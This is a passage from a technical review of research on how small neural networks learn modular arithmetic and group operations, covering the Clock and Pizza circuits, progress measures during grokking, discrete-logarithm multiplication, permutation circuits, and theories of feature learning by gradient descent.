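The algorithm needs the first term in the brackets, the only one that doesn't depend on φ. He and colleagues found that the neurons at each frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds up many such neurons, the other two terms cancel and the first remains.

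The same argument works approximately for the ReLU, because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|). The contributions from x cancel across the phases, and |x| is symmetric around zero, like x². He and colleagues checked this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for ReLU networks in which the waves for a and b have separate random phases. If each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

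Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that are closer to the original. Their networks added modulo 59, and their attention layers always gave a and b equal weight. They explained the MLP with the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

taken over one full turn of φ. The MLP approximates this integral as a sum of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose position depends on the neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of its weights. In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

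Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The limit was between 48% and 70%, so their proof guarantees much less than the network achieves.

With equal attention, the size of the result also depends on a − b, as it does in the squared example, so the signal nearly vanishes when a and b are almost half a turn apart. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which compensates for this. As a result, the logits as a whole fit the formula without that dependence better (R² = 0.98) than the one with it (0.86).

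These accounts explain how a ReLU layer can multiply waves when it receives only their sum. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, two of the attention heads also send products to the MLP, so these accounts apply only partly.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into progress measures, quantities that improve gradually before test accuracy jumps. Once researchers know the finished network's key frequencies, they can compute both measures for any copy saved earlier in training.

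Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) at the key frequencies. It measures how well the rotation circuit would perform without interference from the rest of the network. It can fall while the network's test answers are still wrong.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the five key frequencies. Removing them destroys nearly all the performance of a network that relies on rotation, but it should do little harm to one that relies on memorized answers, which should be spread over many frequencies. A rising excluded loss therefore means the network's correct training answers depend more and more on the rotation circuit.

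### Three phases of training

The two measures divide the training run into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls with the training loss | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

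During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it gradually switches from memorization to the method that uses those frequencies, although the training and test losses barely change. Excluded loss, which is measured with the key frequencies removed, rises in this phase. This indicates that the memorized part is already weakening, because if it were intact, the network could still use it without the key frequencies and excluded loss would stay low. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation, then more sharply during cleanup.

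Test accuracy jumps during cleanup because the logits are roughly the sum of a rotation part and a memorized part. Both parts favor the correct answer on training pairs, but the memorized part adds errors on test pairs. Suppose the rotation part puts the correct answer's logit 4 above a wrong answer's, but the memorized part favors the wrong answer by 6, so the network gives the wrong answer. If that 6 shrinks to 3, the network gives the correct answer, even if the rotation part hasn't changed. Test accuracy can therefore rise quickly although both parts change gradually.

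Nanda and colleagues tested whether memorization was interfering with the network's answers. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits of copies saved earlier in training, accuracy rose, so those copies already contained a partly working circuit whose results the rest of the network obscured. Both possible explanations of the plateau are partly right for this network, because the features grow over thousands of epochs and memorization masks them until cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the rotation circuit can fit the data with smaller weights than memorization can.

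The four networks with other seeds also finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), another transformer trained on addition modulo 113 fitted its training data by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939.

Mehendale and Chopra examined the cleanup more closely in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026). They trained transformers of the same design on addition modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. Before the transition, each of the main weight matrices needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. Afterwards, 8 to 13 were enough, which fits the idea that the network discards memorized detail. But the rank of the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, so much of the simplification came after the jump in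 test accuracy and cannot have caused it. Forcing these weights to be low-rank from the start did not make the networks generalize sooner either.

The boundary between the last two phases may also depend on the network. When He and colleagues trained their attention-free network on 75% of the table with weight decay, it grokked. Its test loss dropped sharply while its weights were still growing, and weight decay became the dominant influence only later. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the weights shrank fastest while test loss was dropping.

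Neither measure can predict when a network will generalize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues suggest a way to do without the key frequencies by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. But this still assumes that the network will solve the task with waves, and they could not tell in advance at what value the jump would happen.

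On other tasks, such measures may have little progress to detect. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). In one run, a network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but took more than 9,000 further epochs to reach 95% test accuracy. Restricted loss, which Lin and Wang adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

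## Other circuits for addition, multiplication and group operations

The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true of small arithmetic networks, other networks that learn to add should learn the rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, and networks trained on related operations should learn related circuits. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, and much of the disagreement is about how closely two computations must match to count as the same algorithm.

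### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply waves in a by waves in b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described networks that average them instead. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave a and b the same constant weight. The constant attention could only add what it received from a and b. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention worked with points inside each circle, which is why its method is called the Pizza.

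Take the circle for frequency k, with w = 2πk/p. The midpoint between the positions of a and b has the coordinates

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the center, at half the angle of a + b. The difference a − b determines how far from the center the midpoint lies, and on which side. Here are four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, at frequency 1:

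| Pair | Distance of midpoint from center | Angle of midpoint | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 205.7° | 51.4° |
| 3 and 5 | 0.62 | 205.7° | 51.4° |
| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 25.7° | 51.4° |
| 2 and 6 | 0.22 | 25.7° | 51.4° |

The midpoints lie on both sides of the center, but doubling the angle brings them together at 51.4°, the position of the number 1. A ReLU layer can double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit for answer c is

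|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's formula multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, so the signal is weak when a and b lie almost opposite each other. Modulo 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the center at frequency 1, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but 2 and 6 in the table come close. Other frequencies make up for this. For 2 and 6, the distance is 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3.

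The network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had three main circles, each with a weaker companion at twice its frequency. Numbers half a turn apart on a main circle are a full turn apart on its companion, so they nearly coincide there and their midpoint is far from the center. The double-frequency waves that Yip and colleagues found in individual neurons compensate in the same way. With only one main circle left in its embedding, the network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, and with all six, 100%.

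### Tests that separate the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for sorting trained networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of the inputs a and b. The two gradients are equal in the Pizza, because the logit depends on the embeddings only through their sum. They generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies the embeddings together.

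Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. It is low when the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

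Zhong and colleagues also tested the two formulas against the logits of the network with constant attention. After they isolated each main circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that blended constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to do so. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

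The two algorithms don't cover every network that learned to add. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the number embeddings lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those solutions.

### Whether a pure Clock exists

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59, grouped the hidden neurons by frequency, and examined what each group as a whole receives before the ReLU. A typical neuron receives

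cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ equals ψ in every neuron, everything the group receives depends only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. If the two phases vary independently, the group receives all four coordinates of a and b separately. It doesn't receive the position of a + b in either case, whereas a pure Clock would have computed that position already.

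With both kinds of attention, the phases were nearly equal in most neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to the group of neurons they examined, as in the Pizza. Only a design that passes the embeddings of a and b to the hidden layer side by side used all four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

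They also found that neither of the earlier measures always separates the two kinds of attention, although typical values of gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between them. With ordinary attention, a few neurons received a wave in a + b, so attention does some of the multiplication and the MLP does the rest, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Even that network is a hybrid by the strict definition, but its logits fit the Clock's formula closely, without the factor that depends on a − b. Similar inputs to the hidden layer therefore don't guarantee similar outputs.

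### Addition as an approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a single description of all these circuits, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem splits a calculation modulo a product into calculations modulo its factors, provided that no two factors share a divisor greater than 1.

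For example, 8 + 11 modulo 15 can be found from remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 2 = 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Modulo 5, it is 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer must be 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is in both lists, and the theorem guarantees exactly one such number every time. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder.

If a wave's frequency divides the modulus, the wave can pick out cosets exactly. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at all numbers in a coset, which are those with the same remainder modulo 6. Because 67 is prime, no wave modulo 67 repeats in fewer than 67 numbers. But the wave of frequency 11 almost repeats after six, because 6 × 11 = 66 is one less than 67. At 0, 6, 12 and 18, the cosine is 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. McCracken and colleagues call a group of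 numbers with such similar values an approximate coset.

Adding 3 and 5 modulo 7 shows how approximate cosets can identify an answer. At each frequency, the Clock's formula gives a positive score to three of the seven possible answers:

| Frequency | Answers with a positive score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6 |

Only the correct answer, 1, is in all three sets. A network adds up the scores instead of intersecting the sets, so a wrong answer can be in several of them and still have a lower total than the correct answer.

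McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies this takes grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose a network picks its frequencies at random and gives them equal strength. For at least a 50% chance that the correct answer always wins by at least a tenth of its score, their bound requires 4 frequencies for a modulus of 113 and 12 for a modulus of a million. The count in the exact theorem also grows at most logarithmically, since a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

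Their experiments covered MLPs and transformers with both kinds of attention, with one to four layers and moduli spanning several orders of magnitude. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. In most settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. Modulo 66, all the architectures favored frequencies that pick out exact cosets. But networks trained on composite moduli often learned only one such frequency along with others that don't divide the modulus, so they didn't use the exact theorem even where it applied.

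MLPs with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, however, use nearly every frequency. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, proved a matching result for an idealized network that adds k numbers and raises each hidden value to the power k. They showed that if the hidden layer is wide enough, and the weights put the correct answer as far ahead of the best wrong one as their overall size allows, each neuron uses one frequency and together the neurons use all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer use only a handful of frequencies, but they don't know why.

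They use "the same algorithm" to mean a shared template. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all neighbors of the starting point before moving further out. Two programs can implement this search with different data structures and very different machine code. The template for addition is to choose a few frequencies, detect for each frequency an approximate coset that contains the answer, and combine the results.

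The Clock and the Pizza both fit this template, but only because it leaves out their differences, such as whether attention multiplies and which pairs get weak scores. Part of the fit is also automatic, since any wave is positive around its peaks and a neuron that computes one will therefore be active on an approximate coset, whatever else the network does. The more informative findings are that first-layer neurons are waves in many different networks and that their number of frequencies grows slowly.

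### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Multiplication modulo a prime looks harder than addition, but a change of labels turns one into the other. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm:

| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

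The numbers 2 and 4 equal 3² and 3⁴ modulo 7, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁶, which equals 1 modulo 7, as does 2 × 4 = 8. Exponents wrap around at 6, so multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is the same as adding their exponents modulo 6. A network could therefore multiply with the rotation circuit if its embedding placed each nonzero number on the circle according to its exponent, called its discrete logarithm.

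In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The embeddings for addition contained a few strong frequencies, while those for multiplication contained all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines with only weak sine components. This early evidence suggested that multiplication needed a different and less orderly representation than addition.

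Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues fits the relabeling idea better. They took a transformer that had grokked one operation, froze its attention and MLP layers, and trained only a new embedding and new output weights on another operation. Frozen layers from addition sped up grokking on multiplication, and vice versa, but frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two. This is expected if both networks combine angles in the same way and differ only in which angle they assign to each number. However, frozen layers from subtraction didn't help even with subtraction, so this kind of transfer test can miss a shared algorithm.

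Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, repeated the experiment of Nanda and colleagues with multiplication in place of addition, and left out zero, which has no discrete logarithm. The network fitted its training data by about epoch 500 and generalized between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then computed the frequencies in two ways, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in the order of their discrete logarithms to base 3:

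| Measure | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. Both columns use the same weights. In the usual order, the spectrum is as flat as Furuta and colleagues had reported, but in the other order it has four peaks, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56.

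A wave that is simple in the discrete logarithm can look complicated in the usual order of the numbers. For example, a wave that alternates between 1 and −1 along the discrete logarithms modulo 7 takes the values 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 on the numbers 1 to 6. This sequence contains sine waves of all three nonzero frequencies, each equally strong. Nguyen's frequency 56 is the same alternating wave for the 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113. For any prime modulus, a wave in the discrete logarithm and its shifted copy together contain every nonzero ordinary frequency in equal amounts.

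The bias toward cosines may have a similar explanation. A wave of even frequency in the discrete logarithm has the same value at a and −a, so in the usual order it is a sum of cosines only. Three of Nguyen's four key frequencies are even. If even frequencies also dominated in the networks of Furuta and colleagues, they would produce this bias.

Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. Among networks trained modulo 113 with different random seeds, about 80% used this mechanism, and the other fifth is unexplained. The evidence is also narrower than for addition, because Nguyen did not remove the key frequencies to test whether the network's answers depend on them.

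### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Addition and multiplication modulo a prime are commutative, meaning the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but combining permutations is not. For example, swapping the first two of five objects and then moving every object one place along gives a different arrangement from doing the two steps in reverse order. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group. In a group, any two elements combine to give an element of the group, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

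Chughtai and colleagues extended the rotation circuit to such groups. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For addition, these are the rotation matrices of the Clock. Representations are built from irreducible ones, and the group of permutations of five objects has seven of these. The sign representation assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices.

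In the algorithm they propose, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The score is highest when c = ab, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. For rotations, this trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score.

They tested it on an MLP with 128 hidden neurons. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Seven neurons belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and two were never active. Removing the standard representation's part of ρ(ab) from the activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

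Across 50 seeds, networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them. They often learned the standard representation instead of another of the same size that performs better for the same total weight. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, where all networks use circuits from one family, from strong universality, where they learn the same specific features. Only the weak form held for the seven groups they studied.

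Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons detect simple properties of the result, such as whether the combined permutation sends object i to position j. The permutations that do so form a coset.

Without multiplying matrices, a neuron can test whether the product ab, in which b acts first, sends object i to position j. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It adds the value of the position where b puts object i and subtracts the value of the position that a sends to j. The result is zero only if these positions are the same, which means that ab sends i to j. A ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron with opposite signs detects those cases. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of i and j identify any permutation.

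Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For more than 99% of neurons, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) than they did overall, and for most they hardly varied within a coset at all. The team also changed the networks for five objects in ways for which the coset account makes clear predictions:

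| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the contributions from both inputs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the contribution from a only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result fits a circuit that looks for zeros, since an absolute value can replace two opposite ReLUs. It is limited evidence against matrix multiplication, because the addition networks of He and colleagues also kept perfect accuracy after the same replacement. The output weights distinguish the two circuits better. Their average correlation was 81% among neurons that respond to the same coset, and about zero among neurons tied to different but closely related subgroups, which often share a representation.

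Most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues also fits the coset explanation, as the standard representation shows. The trace of its matrix for abc⁻¹ equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, minus 1. A network that tests where each object goes and counts agreements will therefore produce logits that follow the trace, even if it never computes a matrix product. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix products except for the sign representation, where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

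In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the two accounts together with a circuit based on ρ-sets. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that each matrix of a representation permutes. In the standard representation, one such set has five vectors, one for each object, which point to the corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the tetrahedron. The permutations that carry one chosen vector to another form a coset, so the vectors connect the matrices directly to the cosets. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their evidence comes from addition and from the permutation results of Stander and colleagues, and they did not test the many other groups.

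### How the basis affects what researchers find

A Fourier transform preserves all the information in the weights, so a network with a flat spectrum may still have a simple feature. The spectrum may be flat only because the chosen waves don't match the task. In recursive feature machines trained on multiplication, the circulant pattern also becomes visible only after the same reordering by discrete logarithms.

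An unsuitable basis can also hide progress during training. Furuta and colleagues tracked how many frequencies in the embedding were strong. This number fell as test accuracy rose for addition, but for multiplication it stayed at its maximum throughout training, even though the network grokked. Only their measure of the balance between sines and cosines changed. Restricted loss would have the same problem if it were computed from a few frequencies with the numbers in their usual order, because no small set of those frequencies contains the circuit.

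A sparse result is better evidence, particularly when the task determines the basis in advance, as it does with the discrete logarithm, but it doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. The permutation networks look sparse in terms of both representations and cosets, because functions that are constant on cosets are concentrated on a few representations. To choose between such accounts, researchers need interventions for which the accounts predict different results.

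## How gradient descent builds features

Some theories explain how gradient descent builds features by following the weights from their random starting values. Most of these theories cover only networks with a single hidden layer, but they predict which feature appears first, how long it takes and how much data it needs. Knowing which circuit a trained network contains doesn't explain how the circuit formed. The neural feature ansatz and FACT don't explain this either, because the ansatz compares two matrices in a trained network and FACT holds only at a stationary point.

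### Features after a single step

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that one gradient step can be enough to find the input directions that matter to the target. Their target f is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained with squared loss. The units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero.

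The first gradient therefore depends only on the target. For a unit with input weights w and output weight a, the largest term in this gradient, averaged over all possible inputs, is

−2a Hw/√(2π),

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of f. Since f doesn't change along irrelevant directions, H turns any vector into a combination of the relevant ones. For example, let f = x₁x₂ with 100 inputs. If w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, …), then Hw = (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0), so 98 of the 100 entries disappear. The remaining terms of the gradient are smaller by a factor of about √d. Damian and colleagues subtract the linear part of the answers beforehand, since it would otherwise dominate.

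The algorithm takes one large gradient step, with weight decay just strong enough to erase the starting weights, then freezes the hidden weights and trains only the output weights. The number of examples it needs grows as d²r + drᵖ, compared with dᵖ for a kernel machine with fixed features. With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100 million, up to constant factors. In an experiment with ten inputs, the target was the sum of a quadratic term and a fourth-degree term in one of the inputs. A network with 100 hidden units learned both terms, while models with fixed features learned only the quadratic.

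For quadratic targets, this result agrees with the neural feature ansatz. With many hidden units, WᵀW after the step is close to a multiple of H², and the AGOP of a purely quadratic target is also H² because its gradient is Hx. For other targets, WᵀW and the AGOP can differ completely. The second derivative of x₁⁴ − 6x₁² + 3 is 12x₁² − 12, which averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. H is then zero and the first step contains hardly any information about x₁, even though x₁ is the only direction in the target's AGOP. The AGOP therefore identifies the directions a network ought to learn, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to find. For targets of this kind, a lower bound from Damian and colleagues suggests that gradient descent needs at least d^(p/2) examples.

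### Slow progress before a jump

Sparse parity, which RFMs can also learn, is a difficult case of this kind. Each input has n entries, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the k relevant ones. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task with new random examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize. In most networks, the error still stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

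None of a million runs succeeded early, which is evidence that gradient descent does not find the relevant entries by wandering at random. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck. Runs that shared the same starting weights also took similar times, even when they received different examples.

Barak and colleagues instead found a weak signal in the gradient from the first step. Suppose a single ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1, and the loss is −y times its output, where the label y is the product of the k relevant input entries, each 1 or −1. The gradient for weight i is the average of −yxᵢ, counting inputs whose entries have a negative sum as zero. If entry i is relevant, yxᵢ is a product of k−1 entries, because xᵢ² = 1. If it is irrelevant, yxᵢ is a product of k+1 entries, which correlates less with the sign of the sum. With n = 5 entries and k = 2, the gradient is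 −0.1875 for the two relevant weights and 0.0625 for the other three, so the first step raises the relevant weights and lowers the others. The difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

An idealized network shows why such steady growth produces a jump. It divides the inputs into k blocks, each with one relevant entry, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. With the same loss, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights stay where they are. For k = 3 and starting weights of 1, every relevant weight w follows dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t). With 10,000 inputs in each block, the errors are approximately:

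| Time t | Relevant weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0% |

The relevant weights grow throughout, but they have no visible effect until their contribution is comparable to the combined noise from 9,999 irrelevant entries. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of 3 or more, the share of training time spent above 49% error approaches 1 as the blocks grow. In ordinary networks, they detected the hidden progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which increased during the plateau.

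Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks needs batches of about nᵏ examples, large enough for the relevant entries to stand out after one step. In experiments, batches of a single example also worked. Networks trained on this task with small fixed training sets and weight decay grokked.

An RFM fits a complete predictor in every round, so it gives no estimate of the number of gradient steps. In these experiments, that number grew as a power of n, and the exponent increased with k.

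### Dormant and active neurons

When a task has several features, gradient descent from very small weights often learns them one at a time. The loss stays level, drops, and levels off again. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern with a two-step procedure for networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. It treats each hidden neuron and its output weights as one unit. A neuron is dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once it affects the output.

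Let r(x) be the part of the answer that the active neurons don't yet explain, and let fᵢ(x) be the contribution of dormant neuron i. In the first step, each dormant neuron separately increases its utility,

Uᵢ = average of fᵢ(x) · r(x),

which measures how well its output matches the unexplained part. While the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their length. The neuron therefore first turns towards a useful feature and then grows, at a rate that increases with its utility. The first neuron to reach a fixed length becomes active.

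In the second step, all the active neurons together minimize the cost,

average of ½‖y(x) − Σ fⱼ(x)‖²,

where the sum covers the active neurons. The loss drops, r(x) changes, and the remaining dormant neurons turn towards whatever is still unexplained. The procedure ends when no dormant neurons are left or the loss can't fall any further nearby.

Suppose a network gives each input xᵢ the coefficient uᵢvᵢ and is trained on the target 3x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and have variance 1. The highest utilities at length 1 are 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, and the two neurons' lengths grow as e³ᵗ and eᵗ. If both lengths start at 0.001, the first neuron becomes active at about t = 2.3 and the second at about t = 6.9. The loss starts at 5, falls to 0.5 after the first neuron becomes active, and falls to 0 after the second does.

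For networks of this simple type, called diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure matches gradient descent with infinitely small steps as the starting weights approach zero. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they only conjectured the resulting sequence of drops, and there is no general proof.

They also applied the procedure to modular addition, in a network whose neurons square their inputs. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed list of p values instead of a one-hot code. They proved that a neuron's utility is highest when its weights are waves at the strongest frequency in this list. Once a large enough group of such neurons has minimized the loss, that frequency disappears from the utility and the next strongest takes its place, so the network should learn the frequencies in decreasing order of strength. For p = 20 and a list with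 strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, the formula predicts a loss of 6.56 that falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. The loss of a network with 18 neurons followed this sequence closely.

The analysis predicts the order and timing of features, and the AGOP offers no comparable prediction. However, the analysis doesn't determine the order in the usual experiments, because a one-hot code contains every frequency at equal strength. The network in the analysis also trains on the entire addition table, so the plateaus are in training loss rather than in test accuracy, where the plateau that defines grokking occurs.

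### Explicit weights for modular addition

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a full set of weights that add modulo p. The network again has one hidden layer that squares its inputs. A neuron with frequency k has these weights for a, b and the answer c:

cos(2πka/p + φ₁), cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) and cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random. As in the networks of He and colleagues, each neuron contributes one useful wave, here ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and other waves that mostly cancel across neurons.

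The random part is smaller relative to the signal in a wider network. With 500 neurons spread evenly over the frequencies, the signal at the correct answer is 250 and the random part is typically about 22. With 48 neurons, one for each frequency modulo 97, the signal is 24 and the random part is typically about 7, so one of the 96 wrong answers will often score highest. Trained networks need fewer neurons than the formula does, because gradient descent adjusts the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases.

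Gromov trained such networks on 49% of the table with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and they grokked. The waves were absent while the network fit its training data and formed when it began to generalize. The phase differences φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ in the trained networks clustered around zero. The weights grew as generalization began, so shrinking weights can't explain why this network generalized.

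The same formula works for any sum of two functions, such as a² + b², if the functions replace a and b inside the cosines. Gromov found no such formula for multiplication, but discrete logarithms give one for nonzero numbers, with p−1 as the modulus.

### Why each neuron settles on one wave

Other weights, including ones that memorize the whole table, can also give correct answers. One argument for why training favors waves is based on the margin, the smallest lead the correct answer has over the best wrong answer for any pair in the table. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) made the argument for sums of two numbers, and Li and colleagues extended it to longer sums.

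Suppose a neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the score for answer c, where the output weights w(c) average zero. Over the whole table, the neuron raises the correct answer above the average answer by

2 × average of u(a) v(b) w(a+b).

The terms with u(a)² and v(b)² drop out because, for a fixed a, the sum a + b takes every value once as b varies. Any list of weights is a sum of waves, and products of waves with different frequencies average to zero here. If the three waves have the same frequency, heights A, B and C, and phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, their average product is

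¼ABC cos(φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

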